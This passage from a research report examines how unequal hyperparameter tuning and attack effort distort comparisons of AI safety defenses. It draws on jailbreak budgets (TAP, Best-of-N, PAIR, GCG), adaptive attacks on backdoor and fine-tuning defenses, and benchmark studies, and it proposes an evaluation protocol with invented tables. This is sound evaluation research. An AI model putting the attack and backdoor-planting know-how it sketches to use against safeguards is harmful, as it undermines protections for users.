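For attacks that use only prompts, *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring effort by the number of calls to the target model. Every such attack has to make these calls, testers can count them exactly, and companies limit them. The score at budget B is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of the first B calls succeeds.

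They compared 11 attacks this way. On one Llama model, the ranking of TAP and Best-of-N depended on the budget. TAP uses a language model to develop a tree of prompts, and Best-of-N keeps trying random variations.

| Calls allowed | TAP | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60.5% | 43.5% |
| 100 | 91.5% | 96.0% |

For the same model, a paper that tested its defense with five calls of Best-of-N would report a much lower attack success rate than one that allowed 100 calls. The best attack also depended on the target. One attack succeeded on 98% of requests to one model and on none of the requests to another.

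Larger budgets also magnify grading errors, because one wrong verdict is enough to count a request as a success. If the automated grader wrongly marks a harmless answer as harmful with probability f, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in B calls is

1 − (1 − f)ᴮ

For f = 0.1%, this is 0.5% after five calls and almost 10% after 100. Errors on variations of the same request are probably correlated, which would reduce the effect.

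Two attacks that make the same number of model calls can take different amounts of effort. He et al. acknowledge that their count of calls omits the length of the prompts, the price of the calls and the human work of writing templates. One handwritten template succeeded on 62% of requests with its first call, a higher rate than Best-of-N reached after ten, but the count leaves out the time its inventors spent developing it. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for testing models, addresses part of this problem by recording the resources used to find an attack prompt separately from those used to sample answers with it.

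He and colleagues also left each attack's own search settings in place, so they equalized how often the attacks were used but not how well they were tuned. With 20 calls, their new attack averaged 81% across five models, compared with 57% for the best older attack they tested. But they designed it after seeing how the others performed, and unequal tuning effort may make a new attack look better than it is, as it can with a new defense.

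### Search effort, attack design and access

Poor tuning may not explain the whole difference when a defense's attack success rate rises from near zero in the original paper to above 90% in a retest, because retests usually change several things at once. Nasr and colleagues searched harder than the original authors, used different kinds of attack and recruited more than 500 people for a red-teaming contest. Access to the model also varied, from its text output alone to its weights. Replacing a fixed list of harmful prompts with a gradient-based attack changes effort, design and access together, since only the gradient-based attack requires access to the weights. Nasr and colleagues caution that their figures are not necessarily comparable across defenses.

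Tramèr and colleagues held access constant by testing each defense under the threat model its authors had claimed, always with full knowledge of the classifier. Their results still don't separate the effect of tuning from that of attack design. They sorted the lessons from their attacks into six themes, including the choice of search method and hyperparameters. That theme applies to 5 of the 13 defenses and is the only theme for 1 of them, so better tuning alone would probably not have exposed most of the weaknesses.

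An attack's design matters even when budgets are equal. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training, allowing each attack ten steps. The extra training lowered PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. GCG needs the model's weights and PAIR does not, so this comparison can't separate the effect of design from that of access to the weights.

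Separating the effects of the three requires testing them in combination, because the effects may not be additive. The invented success rates below illustrate this for attacks on one defense, with access held fixed.

| Attack | Published settings | Best of 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10% | 15% |
| Designed for this defense | 20% | 90% |

If a retest reported only the increase from 10% to 90%, readers would not see that tuning adds 5 points to the standard attack and 70 to the new one. Because the effect differs between the attacks, neither figure can be taken as the effect of tuning in general.

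A full experiment would fill in this table twice for every defense, once for an attacker who sees only the model's answers and once for an attacker who has the weights. Each attack would need a version that works from answers alone and a version that can also use the weights. At 50 trials per search, the four searches would take 200 trials per defense. Results for smaller budgets would need no extra runs, because Dodge and colleagues' method can estimate them from the same trials. The testers would keep the test prompts, the grader and the limits on each run the same throughout the searches, then rerun each winning configuration with fresh seeds and prompts. They would also run the new attacks on an undefended model, to check whether a new design defeats the defense or works better on every model.

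Design would be the hardest of the three to control, because inventing an attack takes trial and error, which is itself a kind of search. Several people could independently design attacks on each defense, with the same number of hours, and log every attempt. Tramèr and colleagues partly did this by describing how they got from first reading each paper to the final attack, because earlier work had usually shown only the successful attack.

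## What published papers disclose about their tuning

Readers of a paper seldom have a log of every attempt, so they must judge the tuning from what the authors chose to report. Statisticians have studied this problem for data analysis methods, mainly by checking how well new methods perform when someone else tests them.

### New methods in their own papers and in later ones

Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013), in *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, surveyed three years of papers in seven journals on supervised classification (training a program to sort examples into known categories). Of the 55 papers that compared methods on real data, 43 introduced a new method, and none of those concluded that its new method was worse than existing ones. The other 12 only compared existing methods, and five named no clear winner.

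This record is less damning than it sounds. Only a little over a third of the 43 papers claimed that their methods outperformed competing ones in general. The rest claimed similar accuracy, sometimes with another advantage such as speed. Researchers also drop ideas that don't work, and nobody expects them to publish every failure.

Leaving failures unpublished still biases what readers see. Boulesteix and colleagues imagine ten teams that try the same useless idea. Eight get disappointing results and publish nothing, one gets a good result by luck, and one adjusts the method until it does well. Readers then find two papers that agree the idea works. The best-of-n calculation also applies across a whole field. With the 5-point standard deviation assumed earlier, the best of ten single trials looks 7.7 points better than average, even if each team ran only one.

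They also describe how researchers treat competing methods worse than their own without intending to cheat. Researchers tend to accept poor results from a competing method's code, but would look for a bug if their own method did badly. They may also choose poor hyperparameters for a competing method because they don't know it well.

Boulesteix and colleagues therefore call for neutral comparison studies, which meet three criteria: the comparison is the paper's main purpose, the authors have no strong stake in any of the methods, and they choose methods, data sets and measures on rational grounds. A paper that introduces a new method fails the first criterion, even when readers use it only to compare the rival methods. Its authors have no reason to favor one rival over another, but they may have given all of them too little attention. In the invented table at the start, the 52% and 66% for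 rivals A and B would be weak evidence that A is the better defense.

Researchers with no stake in a method can still tune it badly. Boulesteix and colleagues advise choosing hyperparameters by standard practice. Hossain and colleagues, who had no stake in Booster, at first underrated it because they used default settings.

*On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) measured how often a new method still ranks above an older one when other people compare them. It studied methods for cleaning data from a microarray that measures chemical marks on DNA, and found 19 pairs of methods that were compared both in the paper introducing the newer method and in at least one later paper by other people. The introducing papers ranked the newer method higher in 18 of the 19 pairs (95%), while the later papers did so in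 64% of 77 comparisons.

If new methods were no better than old ones, they would win about half the time, so a 64% win rate suggests real progress. The drop from 95% suggests that the results in the papers that introduced the methods were too optimistic. Buchka and colleagues compared the same pairs of methods across papers, so a general tendency for newer methods to be better can't explain the drop. But they counted only wins, not margins, so their figures don't show how much of each claimed advantage disappeared. The person who extracted the results also knew which papers had introduced the new methods.

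When every test within a paper was counted separately, the newer method won 83% of the tests in papers that introduced it and 61% in later papers. Authors were evidently willing to report individual tests that their method lost, so the detailed tables were more balanced than the overall ranking.

Buchka and colleagues defined neutrality more loosely than the 2013 criteria do. They counted a later paper as neutral toward two methods even if it introduced a third, though the first two may get little tuning in such a paper. If careless settings hurt newer, less familiar methods more than established ones, poor tuning in the later papers could explain some of the drop.

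### Four methods tested on their rivals' terms

In *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment rather than a survey. They took two methods for the same task, reproduced each paper's results, and then tested each method using the other paper's data sets, competing methods and measures of success. Boulesteix coauthored both this study and the one by Buchka and colleagues, so the two studies are not fully independent.

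They did this for two tasks. PINSPlus and NEMO group cancer patients into subtypes using several kinds of molecular data. A good grouping separates patients whose survival differs. SFMEB and MBCdeg look for genes whose activity differs between two groups of samples.

| Method | Tested as in its own paper | Tested as in the other paper |
|---|---|---|
| PINSPlus | Clearly the best of four methods | Among the three worst at separating patients by survival |
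| NEMO | Best overall, by a smaller margin | Still ahead of the competing methods |
| SFMEB | First in 13 of 15 settings | Behind every competitor in 17 of 24 settings |
| MBCdeg | Good in most settings, with some complete failures | Behind every competitor in 10 of 15 settings |

Three of the four methods lost their advantage. The exception was NEMO, whose authors had originally evaluated it with a test taken from their own earlier benchmark, so they had fixed most of the test's design before they had results for NEMO.

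Nießl and colleagues also swapped the parts of each test one at a time and found that the data sets affected the results most. This is surprising for the cancer methods because both papers used the same public source. All ten cancer types in NEMO's test were also among the 34 in PINSPlus's, and on its own version of those ten, PINSPlus found significant survival differences in nine. But the two groups had prepared the data differently. For one type of measurement, the NEMO group kept the 5,000 most variable values per patient, while the PINSPlus group kept between about 22,000 and 375,000. Such choices seem minor, but so did the prompt template until Qi and colleagues changed it and nearly doubled the score of the first TAR model.

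Nießl and colleagues discuss four possible causes of the losses:

- Authors may choose a test that suits their method, for instance by leaving rivals at default settings.
- They may adjust the method to the data on which they develop it.
- Later users know the method less well and choose worse settings.
- Later tests may ask the method to do something it was not meant for.

The experiment does not show how much each cause contributed. Nießl and colleagues don't assume that any of the original authors rigged a test, and they warn against generalizing from four methods.

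The researchers who retested the methods could not isolate the effect of tuning, partly because they did little tuning themselves. They kept the methods' original settings on the new data and fixed them before seeing any results. This kept the researchers from favoring a method, but PINSPlus's inventors might have chosen different settings for NEMO's data. The losses therefore reflect optimism in the original papers and possibly under-tuning in the retest. For MBCdeg, a different value of the main hyperparameter didn't help.

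Both cancer papers included a competing method called SNF, but with different settings. One allowed at most 5 patient groups and ran 10 iterations, and the other allowed up to 15 groups and ran 30 iterations. The two versions gave considerably different results, although neither was consistently better. Readers therefore can't assume that a method was run the same way in two papers.

A default option in the software used to compute accuracy in SFMEB's own test inflated some competitors' scores. When Nießl and colleagues corrected this mistake, SFMEB's lead grew.

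These four methods are probably not typical. Nießl and colleagues needed papers with public code that reproduced the published results, and most candidates did not meet that condition. Authors who share working code may be more careful than average, so the losses could be larger for other methods.

### Weak baselines in 60 of 76 papers

*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviews papers that use neural networks to solve the equations of fluid flow. Standard software already solves these equations, so the main attraction of a neural network is speed. Of 82 papers that compared the two, 76 claimed the neural network did better. McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 of those 76 (79%) had used a weak baseline.

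McGreivy and Hakim looked for two faults. Some papers compared a fast, rough neural network with standard software running at high precision. Standard software can also run many times faster on a coarser grid, with less accuracy, so a large speedup in such a comparison could come from the difference in accuracy alone. Other papers chose a standard program that was much slower than the best one available. When they were unsure whether a paper had broken a rule, they did not count it as a clear violation.

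McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the baseline beat the neural network in seven. Lu and colleagues had reported a solver 24 times as fast as standard software, but it was ten times slower than the stronger baseline. In the other three, the neural network kept a smaller lead. McGreivy and Hakim mostly picked highly cited papers on simple problems, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field.

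Running the baseline at needlessly high precision is close to leaving it untuned, since grid resolution is a setting that can be tuned. Choosing a slow program as the baseline is a different fault, because tuning cannot fix it. The 79% includes both faults, so it does not measure how often hyperparameters were tuned unequally. The nearest equivalent in safety would be comparing the attack success rates of two defenses when one leaves the model more useful than the other.

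McGreivy and Hakim also estimated how often authors leave out unfavorable results. They randomly sampled 60 papers on another type of neural network, which researchers in the field know to be slower than standard software at these problems. Five mentioned relative speed in the abstract, and only seven mentioned it at all. Of the 76 papers that claimed to outperform standard software, 61 made the claim in the abstract. If safety researchers behave the same way, a missing comparison with an obvious rival or attack is a mild warning that the comparison may have gone badly. McGreivy and Hakim attribute the omissions to good intentions as well as career incentives, since people who hope to show that a method is useful are less interested in reporting where it isn't.

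### Backdoor defenses at default settings

The closest equivalent for safety defenses is *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), in which Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers that propose defenses against backdoors. Nearly all the papers came from nine leading AI and security conferences. A backdoor is hidden behavior that an attacker plants in a model, often by adding altered examples to its training data. The model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in an image.

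They report that authors set the hyperparameters of most defenses by experiment and gave no clear strategy for choosing them in a new situation. Someone who wants to use such a defense on a different model, or test it as a baseline, has to guess the values or copy the published ones.

About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker. Fewer than half reported the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, so readers of the others may not be able to tell whether the chosen settings sacrificed accuracy for safety. Some of the papers that left it out cover only backdoor detection, where the model's accuracy matters less.

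Abad and colleagues then tested 15 defenses themselves on three image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 and the much larger ImageNet. They used the default settings in each defense's official code. To measure how much a defense's results depend on the data, they calculated

average of |attack success rate on one dataset − mean rate over all datasets|

over all datasets and experiments. If a defense had attack success rates of 10%, 20% and 90% on the three collections, the mean would be 40%, the differences would be 30, 20 and 50 points, and the score would be 33.

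Most defenses varied widely. Three had scores near zero, but two of these reduced the model's ImageNet accuracy to almost nothing, and the third failed on ImageNet altogether.

The best defense also depended on the dataset, so a comparison on only one dataset could have favored either of two defenses, NAD or Metasift. On CIFAR-100, NAD was among the best, with average accuracy above 60% and attack success between about 20% and 33%, while Metasift cut accuracy to roughly 10%. On ImageNet, Metasift kept accuracy between 66% and 80% and stopped nearly all attacks, while NAD severely damaged the model.

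These results show that default settings often fail to carry over, but not whether the defenses would have worked with better settings. Abad and colleagues consider defaults the only fair and realistic choice and acknowledge that they probably underestimated several defenses as a result. Chance also affected the results. In ten runs of one test, the attack success rate varied greatly for more than half the defenses.

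They advise authors to run a new defense at its defaults if the rivals run at theirs, and otherwise to spend the same tuning effort on every defense. A weakness of the first option is that authors choose a new defense's defaults during development, often on the data they later use for the comparison, whereas the rivals' defaults come from other people's experiments.

Abad and colleagues don't report how many papers tuned their own defense more than its rivals. They recorded each paper's datasets, models, attacks, rival defenses and code availability, among other things, but not how many configurations its authors tried or how they chose the rivals' settings.

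Counts from related areas are at most weak evidence about tuning in papers on safety defenses. In the audit of 64 papers on LoRA variants, 46 used a fixed learning rate, and five of the eight unlearning benchmarks that Chew and colleagues reviewed used the same settings for every method. But most LoRA variants aren't safety defenses, eight benchmarks are a small group, and a shared setting doesn't show which method it favored. None of these reviews establishes how common unequal tuning is in papers on safety defenses, whether it is becoming rarer, or how often it extends to the attack.

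### Reading the settings in two safety papers

The two papers below illustrate what a reader may infer from different kinds of disclosure, but they are not evidence of how common each practice is.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, propose a defense for companies that fine-tune models on data that may contain harmful examples. The defense limits the share of safety examples on which the model may get noticeably worse. They compared it with seven other defenses, whose own hyperparameters they "reproduced verbatim from the originating papers wherever applicable". They report a hyperparameter search for their own method.

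This disclosure is fairly informative. Readers know that the competing methods ran mostly at values their inventors chose, while the new method's values came from a search. The new method used one configuration for all nine combinations of model and task in the main test, which limits how closely anyone could have fitted it to a particular result. All methods ran with three seeds.

Readers can't tell how well the rival defenses would perform with their best settings. After Qwen-3.5-4B was fine-tuned on a sentiment task, the versions protected by two 2024 defenses, Vaccine and Booster, gave harmful answers to 69% and 67% of harmful prompts, compared with 55% for ordinary fine-tuning. Entesari and Fazlyab conclude that this type of defense redistributes harm instead of controlling it. Unsuitable settings could also explain the result, because nobody in 2024 could have tuned a defense for this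 newer model. The defended versions also went through 20 passes of safety training before the attack, while the undefended model went through three passes of ordinary safety training.

The results on grade-school mathematics raise a subtler problem. These are averages for the same model.

| Defense | Harmful answers | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| SafeGrad | 49.5% | 54.2% |
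| SafeLoRA | 35.8% | 13.5% |
| AsFT | 34.8% | 13.8% |
| New defense | 36.0% | 26.7% |

Before this fine-tuning, the safety-trained model gave 35.0% harmful answers. Entesari and Fazlyab argue that the new defense is best because it lets the model learn the most mathematics among the defenses that keep harm near that level. AsFT restricts fine-tuning with a penalty whose strength can be adjusted, but they ran it at only one strength. A weaker penalty would presumably let the model learn more mathematics and become somewhat more harmful. The table gives only one point on AsFT's trade-off between learning and harm, so it can't show whether another setting would match the new defense. The new defense's accuracy also had a standard deviation of 11 points across the three seeds, so its lead over AsFT is only about two standard errors.

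Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose an addition to existing unlearning methods, and their baseline is each method without the addition. They ran eleven methods using the public OpenUnlearning code from Dorna and colleagues. Shared code makes it less likely that a faulty reimplementation put one method at a disadvantage, but it doesn't show that anyone searched for good settings for each method.

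Poor settings would matter more than usual here because of how the addition works. The original model, from before unlearning, drafts each answer. The system then calculates

average over the answer's tokens of (log p under the original model − log p under the unlearned model)

and rejects the draft if the result is above a threshold, since a large gap suggests that the answer contains something the model was supposed to forget. On other topics, the first draft almost always passes. The finished system therefore keeps most of the original model's knowledge even if the unlearning method did a lot of damage, and the worse the damage, the larger the improvement looks. With the smallest set of data to forget, the addition raised the retention score of a method called CEU from 0.25 to 0.97. Better settings for CEU might have narrowed that gap considerably. The 0.97 itself is less open to this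 doubt, because most of the retained knowledge comes from the original model.

The settings may explain some of the failures in Tiwary and colleagues' tests. Ten of the eleven methods, including NPO and SimNPO, failed Tiwary and colleagues' criterion for retention when used alone. NPO and SimNPO had kept nearly all their usefulness on the same benchmark after Dorna and colleagues' separate searches. But the two groups measured retention differently and mostly used models of different sizes, which could explain the different results instead.

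To resolve such doubts, readers need the values that the authors tried and rejected as well as the final settings. Chew and colleagues published theirs, so readers can tell that some of their searches were probably too narrow. When a paper gives only the winning values, outsiders have to reconstruct the search from the scores, as Dodge and colleagues did.

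## Protocols that equalize tuning

Researchers who want to tune every method equally must first decide what to equalize, because matching methods on one measure usually leaves them unequal on another. They can match the number of trials, the compute, the hours of human work, the width of the search space, or the prior knowledge of good settings.

Suppose defense A has one hyperparameter and defense B has three. For each hyperparameter, a quarter of the search range works, and B works only if all three values are good at once. A random trial succeeds with probability 1/4 for A and 1/64 for B, so the chances of at least one success in ten trials are

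A: 1 − (3/4)¹⁰ = 94%

B: 1 − (63/64)¹⁰ = 15%

B would need 183 trials to match A. Better prior knowledge would reduce that number. If B's inventors had published narrower ranges, and half of each range worked, each trial would succeed with probability 1/8, and ten trials would be enough 74% of the time.

Equal numbers of trials can also take unequal amounts of computing time. Bolatov, Shulgin and colleagues (2026) found in *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* that, on one image task, a step of SOAP needed only 0.3% more arithmetic than a step of AdamW but took almost three times as long. Methods can also share a search space, as all the fine-tuning attacks did in Hossain and colleagues' work, but a range that suits one method may not suit another. Human effort is the hardest to equalize because most of it happens before anyone starts recording it.

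What to equalize depends on the purpose of the comparison, since a method can win one fair test and lose another. Xu (2026), in *Survey of Optimizers*, distinguishes three fair tests of a method: its best result with a comparable search budget, its result when a published rule supplies the settings, and the size of the region of settings in which it works well.

### Prior knowledge as part of the method

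In *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, Sivaprasad, Mai and colleagues (2020) treat prior knowledge as part of the method. They define an optimizer as an update rule together with a prior, a probability distribution that sets which hyperparameter values to try and how often. The same update rule with two different priors therefore counts as two different optimizers.

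1. Fix one prior for each optimizer and use it on every task. Inventors rarely publish one, so Sivaprasad and colleagues estimated the priors. They searched wide ranges on a set of benchmark tasks, kept the configurations that came within 20% of the best result, and fitted a distribution to the surviving values of each hyperparameter.
2. For each task, draw many configurations from the prior, train with each, and store the results in a library.
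3. Simulate a search with a budget of B trials by drawing B results from the library and keeping the best.
4. Repeat the simulation many times and average. The average is the expected quality at budget B, which the formula for expected validation performance also gives directly.
5. Do this for a range of budgets and compare the optimizers at each one.

They count the budget in trials because the formula needs independent draws, but they found that their conclusions also held when they counted time.

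A study compared two ways of tuning Adam on nine tasks: tuning only the learning rate, with the other three hyperparameters left at their defaults, and tuning all four. On every classification task, tuning only the learning rate gave better results on average for budgets of up to 16 trials. With more trials, tuning all four gave better results on some tasks. At every budget, Adam with only its learning rate tuned was the most likely to be best across the nine tasks, while versions of SGD were about 20% worse at small budgets and 10% worse at large ones.

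This seems to contradict the argument by Choi and colleagues that a fully tuned general method should never lose to its own special case. But that argument depends on having enough trials to find the good settings, and Sivaprasad and colleagues measured what happens with fewer. They also object that Choi and colleagues chose search spaces by hand for each dataset, which requires knowledge a newcomer to the dataset would not have.

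Sivaprasad and colleagues overstate when they describe their procedure as "entirely free of arbitrary human choices". The 20% cutoff is a human choice, and they estimated the priors on largely the same tasks they used for the comparison. They want inventors to publish priors in future, which would help anyone who later has to tune a rival defense. But inventors could fit a narrow prior to a well-known benchmark, so a fair test of a published prior needs tasks that its inventors did not use.

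### AlgoPerf's two rulesets

AlgoPerf, a competition between training algorithms, uses the same idea, with outside organizers running the tests. They measure how long each submitted algorithm takes to reach a target score on each of several tasks, using the same hardware for everyone. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results.

Under the external tuning ruleset, entrants declare one search space for all tasks. The organizers draw five configurations from it and record the fastest one's time. They repeat this five times with different seeds and use the median, so one lucky search can't decide the score. A wide search space is risky because all five draws may miss the configurations that work well.

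Under the self-tuning ruleset, an algorithm may use one fixed configuration or adjust its settings as it runs, but any time it spends trying settings counts as training time. The time limit was three times as long to allow for this.

The first competition had 18 submissions from 10 teams. A version of Shampoo won the external ruleset, training about 28% faster than the baseline, NAdamW, which is a relative of AdamW. Schedule-Free AdamW, which needs no planned decay of the learning rate, won the self-tuning ruleset and was the only entry to beat that baseline, training about 8% faster. It was also about 10% faster than the external baseline on the seven tasks where both succeeded, even though the external baseline ran five configurations in parallel.

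The median rule affected the results on one image task. Several submissions reached the target in at least one of their five searches, but only one did so in at least three. If the competition had counted each submission's best search, all of these submissions would have succeeded.

*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports an update with 13 self-tuning submissions and nine tasks, including a new language-modeling task. An improved Schedule-Free AdamW came first. The runner-up was nominally AdEMAMix, which adds a slow-moving average of past gradients to AdamW. But its settings phased in that average over 500,000 steps, and the tasks lasted at most about 113,000, so the submission was in effect a well-tuned AdamW. A submission that used the slow average as intended came twelfth.

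They also ran 100 configurations of each of four algorithms on every task. In the table, a score is the time limit divided by the time needed to reach the target, averaged over the nine tasks. Some times are extrapolated from unfinished runs. A configuration fails if it scores 0.2 or less.

| Algorithm | Hyperparameters tuned | Best single configuration | Best configuration for each task | Configurations that failed |
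|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 3 | 0.99 | 1.51 | 70% |
| DiLoCo | 4 | 0.79 | 1.28 | 1% |
| Muon | 5 | 0.93 | 1.97 | 71% |
| AdEMAMix | 7 | 0.58 | 1.40 | 85% |

Muon is best for someone who can tune separately for each task, and NAdamW is best for someone who must use one configuration everywhere. With a budget of five trials or fewer, DiLoCo had the highest expected score because almost none of its configurations failed. Three of the four algorithms therefore rank first under some criterion, even though all four had the same number of trials. The number of hyperparameters doesn't fully explain the failure rates, since DiLoCo had one more than NAdamW. The rates also depend on how wide a search space the researchers chose for each algorithm.

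### What a careful comparison costs

AlgoPerf takes too much compute for most research groups to copy. Scoring the first competition took about 49,000 hours on machines with eight GPUs each. The benchmark by Bolatov and colleagues is closer to what an ordinary research group could run. They compared seven optimizers on four tasks with diffusion models, which learn to generate text, molecules or images by removing noise. Each optimizer had 100 trials on two tasks and 50 on the other two, for 2,100 trials across all seven. They then retrained each optimizer's best configuration on each task with three seeds, which took another 84 runs. The whole benchmark used about 1,400 GPU-hours.

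Most of the compute savings came from keeping the trials short. Each trial ran for at most a fifth of the full training length, and the software stopped unpromising ones early. The 2,100 trials therefore took no more training than 420 full runs.

Short trials are reasonable for choosing settings within one method but risky for comparing methods. On one text task, Schedule-Free AdamW had the lowest error at every check from step 7,500 to step 25,500 of 30,000, but finished last. Safety researchers should be especially careful, because a defense that only delays an attack will look excellent if every trial attack is short.

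Bolatov and colleagues detected some very small differences between optimizers with only three seeds, because they compared the optimizers within each seed. On the molecule task, scores varied by about 0.013 between seeds, but a seed that raised one optimizer's score raised the others' too, so they could detect differences of 0.003. Safety researchers can do the same by testing all defenses with the same seeds and prompts. This pairing will help less if a seed that is good for one defense isn't good for another, as with RepNoise and BECON.

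After this tuning, AdamW lost clearly on one of the four tasks and by less than 0.3% on another, and no other method clearly beat it on the remaining two. Ten of the chosen hyperparameter values were still at the edge of their search ranges, so the benchmark probably left some methods under-tuned.

### Tuning on an attack the defender can simulate

To tune a defense, researchers need an attack to score each trial. If they use the attack from the final test, the result will be too optimistic, because a real defender doesn't know the attack in advance. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) solves this problem for defenses that remove backdoors from image classifiers.

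In Lukas and Kerschbaum's protocol, the defender has a possibly backdoored model and a small set of trusted images. To choose settings, the defender plants a backdoor with BadNets, a simple attack that stamps a visible patch on training images. Because the defender knows this trigger, they can easily measure how well each configuration removes the backdoor. Lukas and Kerschbaum ran a grid search this way for every defense. Among the configurations that reduced accuracy by at most 2 points, they chose the one with the lowest attack success rate. They then fixed the settings and also tested the defenses on other attacks.

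The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10 when the defender had a set of trusted images 1% the size of the training data. Weight decay here means ordinary fine-tuning with a penalty on large weights. Neural Cleanse is designed to reconstruct the trigger and train the model to ignore it.

| Attack | No defense | Lukas and Kerschbaum's defense | Weight decay | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
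| BadNets (used for tuning) | 100% | 3% | 13% | 13% |
| A-Blend | 94% | 0% | 45% | 72% |
| A-Patch | 100% | 0% | 12% | 53% |
| Refool | 38% | 3% | 6% | 26% |
| Adv | 98% | 1% | 64% | 95% |
| WaNet | 29% | 4% | 14% | 28% |

Weight decay and Neural Cleanse tie on BadNets, the attack used for tuning, but weight decay does better on the other five attacks. Testing on BadNets alone would not have shown this difference. Tuned weight decay also beats most of the specialized defenses. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences are weak evidence.

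Adaptive attacks are designed against a specific defense, so testing on attacks merely kept out of tuning does not replace them. Lukas and Kerschbaum designed two adaptive attacks against their own defense. One, which splits the trigger into several small pieces, succeeded at least 35% of the time. The other, which requires control of the whole training process, succeeded at least 75% of the time.

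A fair comparison of defenses should also equalize what each defender knows. *TARE* (2026) gives every backdoor defense the same 5% sample of clean training data, but no poisoned examples or knowledge of the trigger.

### A worked protocol for three defenses

In the invented comparison at the start of the report, the new defense had 60 trials and rivals A and B had one each. A fairer version could work as follows.

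Before any training, the group writes down the threat model, including the maximum number of fine-tuning steps and harmful examples an attacker may use. It also declares a search space for each defense and each attack. The first trial of each defense uses its published setting, and the remaining trials are random. To limit the loss of usefulness, the group allows accuracy to fall at most 2 points below the undefended model's 63% and overrefusal to rise at most 5 points. Unlike OpenUnlearning's harmonic mean, this limit can't reward a defense for trading a lot of usefulness for more safety. Finally, the group sets aside test prompts that no search will use.

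The group then chooses three kinds of attack. The tuning attack is ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples, which any defender can simulate. The held-out attack is a different kind of fine-tuning that plays no part in tuning the defenses. For the adaptive attack, someone outside the group has 20 hours per defense to design an attack specific to it.

| Stage | Defense trainings | Attack runs |
|---|---|---|
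| 1. Search for the best tuning attack on the undefended model, 40 trials | 0 | 40 |
| 2. Tune three defenses, 30 trials each, with three attack settings per trial | 90 | 270 |
| 3. Retrain each chosen defense with three new seeds | 9 | 0 |
| 4. Search again on each defended model, three attacks with 40 trials each | 0 | 360 |
| 5. Search the held-out attack and the three adaptive attacks on the undefended model, 40 trials each | 0 | 160 |
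| 6. Rerun the winning attacks with new seeds on the test prompts | 0 | 96 |
| Total | 99 | 926 |

In stage 2, the group attacks each trial configuration with three strong settings from stage 1 that have very different learning rates, and records the highest success rate. With only one attack setting, the search might pick a defense that only disrupts attacks at that learning rate. Among the configurations that stay within the usefulness limit, the group picks the one with the lowest recorded rate. The undefended model gets no trials because its training is already finished. If the group could still change that training, ordinary training would also get 30 trials.

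A full 40-trial attack search for every defense configuration would take 3,600 runs in stage 2. Using three fixed attack settings instead reduces this to 270, but may favor a configuration that is weak against other settings. Stage 4 exposes that weakness by repeating the search after the defense configuration is chosen. To save compute, the group searches on only one of the three retrained versions of each defense, so the attacks may be slightly too weak against the other two.

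Stage 6 runs three attacks on each defense, with three attack seeds on each of its three retrained versions, for 27 runs per defense. It runs five attacks on the undefended model, with three seeds each. The published table might look like this, again with invented numbers.

| Model | Accuracy | Overrefusal | Tuning attack | Held-out attack | Adaptive attack | Highest single run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
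| New defense | 61% | 9% | 36% | 55% | 71% | 79% |
| Rival A | 61% | 8% | 38% | 47% | 58% | 66% |
| Rival B | 62% | 6% | 57% | 64% | 73% | 80% |
| No defense | 63% | 5% | 89% | 90% | 91% | 94% |

The new defense is slightly ahead on the attack used for tuning, but rival A is better on the other two. Someone deciding whether to release the weights should look mainly at the last two columns, because an attacker can choose the best attack and keep the best run. Comparing the highest runs is fair because each defense had 27 runs.

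Along with the table, the group should publish the search spaces, the configuration and result of every trial, and a log of the hours spent on adaptive attacks. Because the searches are random, readers can use the trial results to estimate how the defenses would have compared if each had been given 5 or 10 trials. They can also split the trials into subsets and check whether each subset leads to the same conclusion, as in defended random search.

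Beyer and colleagues also recommend comparing attacks at equal effort or at equal success rates, since a comparison that matches neither is hard to interpret. They advise documenting details such as number precision and the chat template. In one test of GCG on a Llama model, reasonable choices of these details gave success rates from 71% to 85%. Two popular automated graders disagreed by up to 25% on particular attacks, so Beyer and colleagues suggest using more than one grader and having people check about 100 answers whenever an attack or defense is new.

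### Cost and unequal resources

If each attack run took one GPU-hour and each defense training run took four, the example protocol would need about 1,320 GPU-hours, close to the number used for the diffusion benchmark. But the 10,000-step attack by O'Brien and colleagues took about 34 GPU-hours, and 926 attacks of that length would take more than 31,000.

Beyer and colleagues want stricter evaluations, but they also explain why researchers have used weaker ones. Attacks on language models take so much compute that larger tests would exclude many academic groups. Small tests let researchers try ideas quickly, and 50 prompts can be enough to reveal a large effect. Shared software would save work, but researchers often find it inflexible and hard to debug, and universities give little credit for maintaining it. Beyer and colleagues also note that fields such as image generation have advanced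 quickly despite flawed measures.

The last point is weaker for defenses than for image generators, because anyone can see that a generated image is bad, but a weak defense looks strong until someone attacks it properly. The argument about cost is better, and the sensible response is to reduce tuning for every defense instead of only for the rivals. Under the assumptions of the earlier best-of-n calculation, ten trials give about two thirds of the benefit of 50. A group that can run only 30 defense trials across three defenses would learn more by giving each defense ten than by giving its own 28 and each rival one. Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues likewise propose running three searches per task instead of five, which would cut AlgoPerf's compute by 40%.

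Saving work for one group can also create work for others. Beyer and colleagues point out that when a paper tests its defense on its own small selection of prompts, later researchers have to rerun all the baselines on that selection to make a fair comparison.

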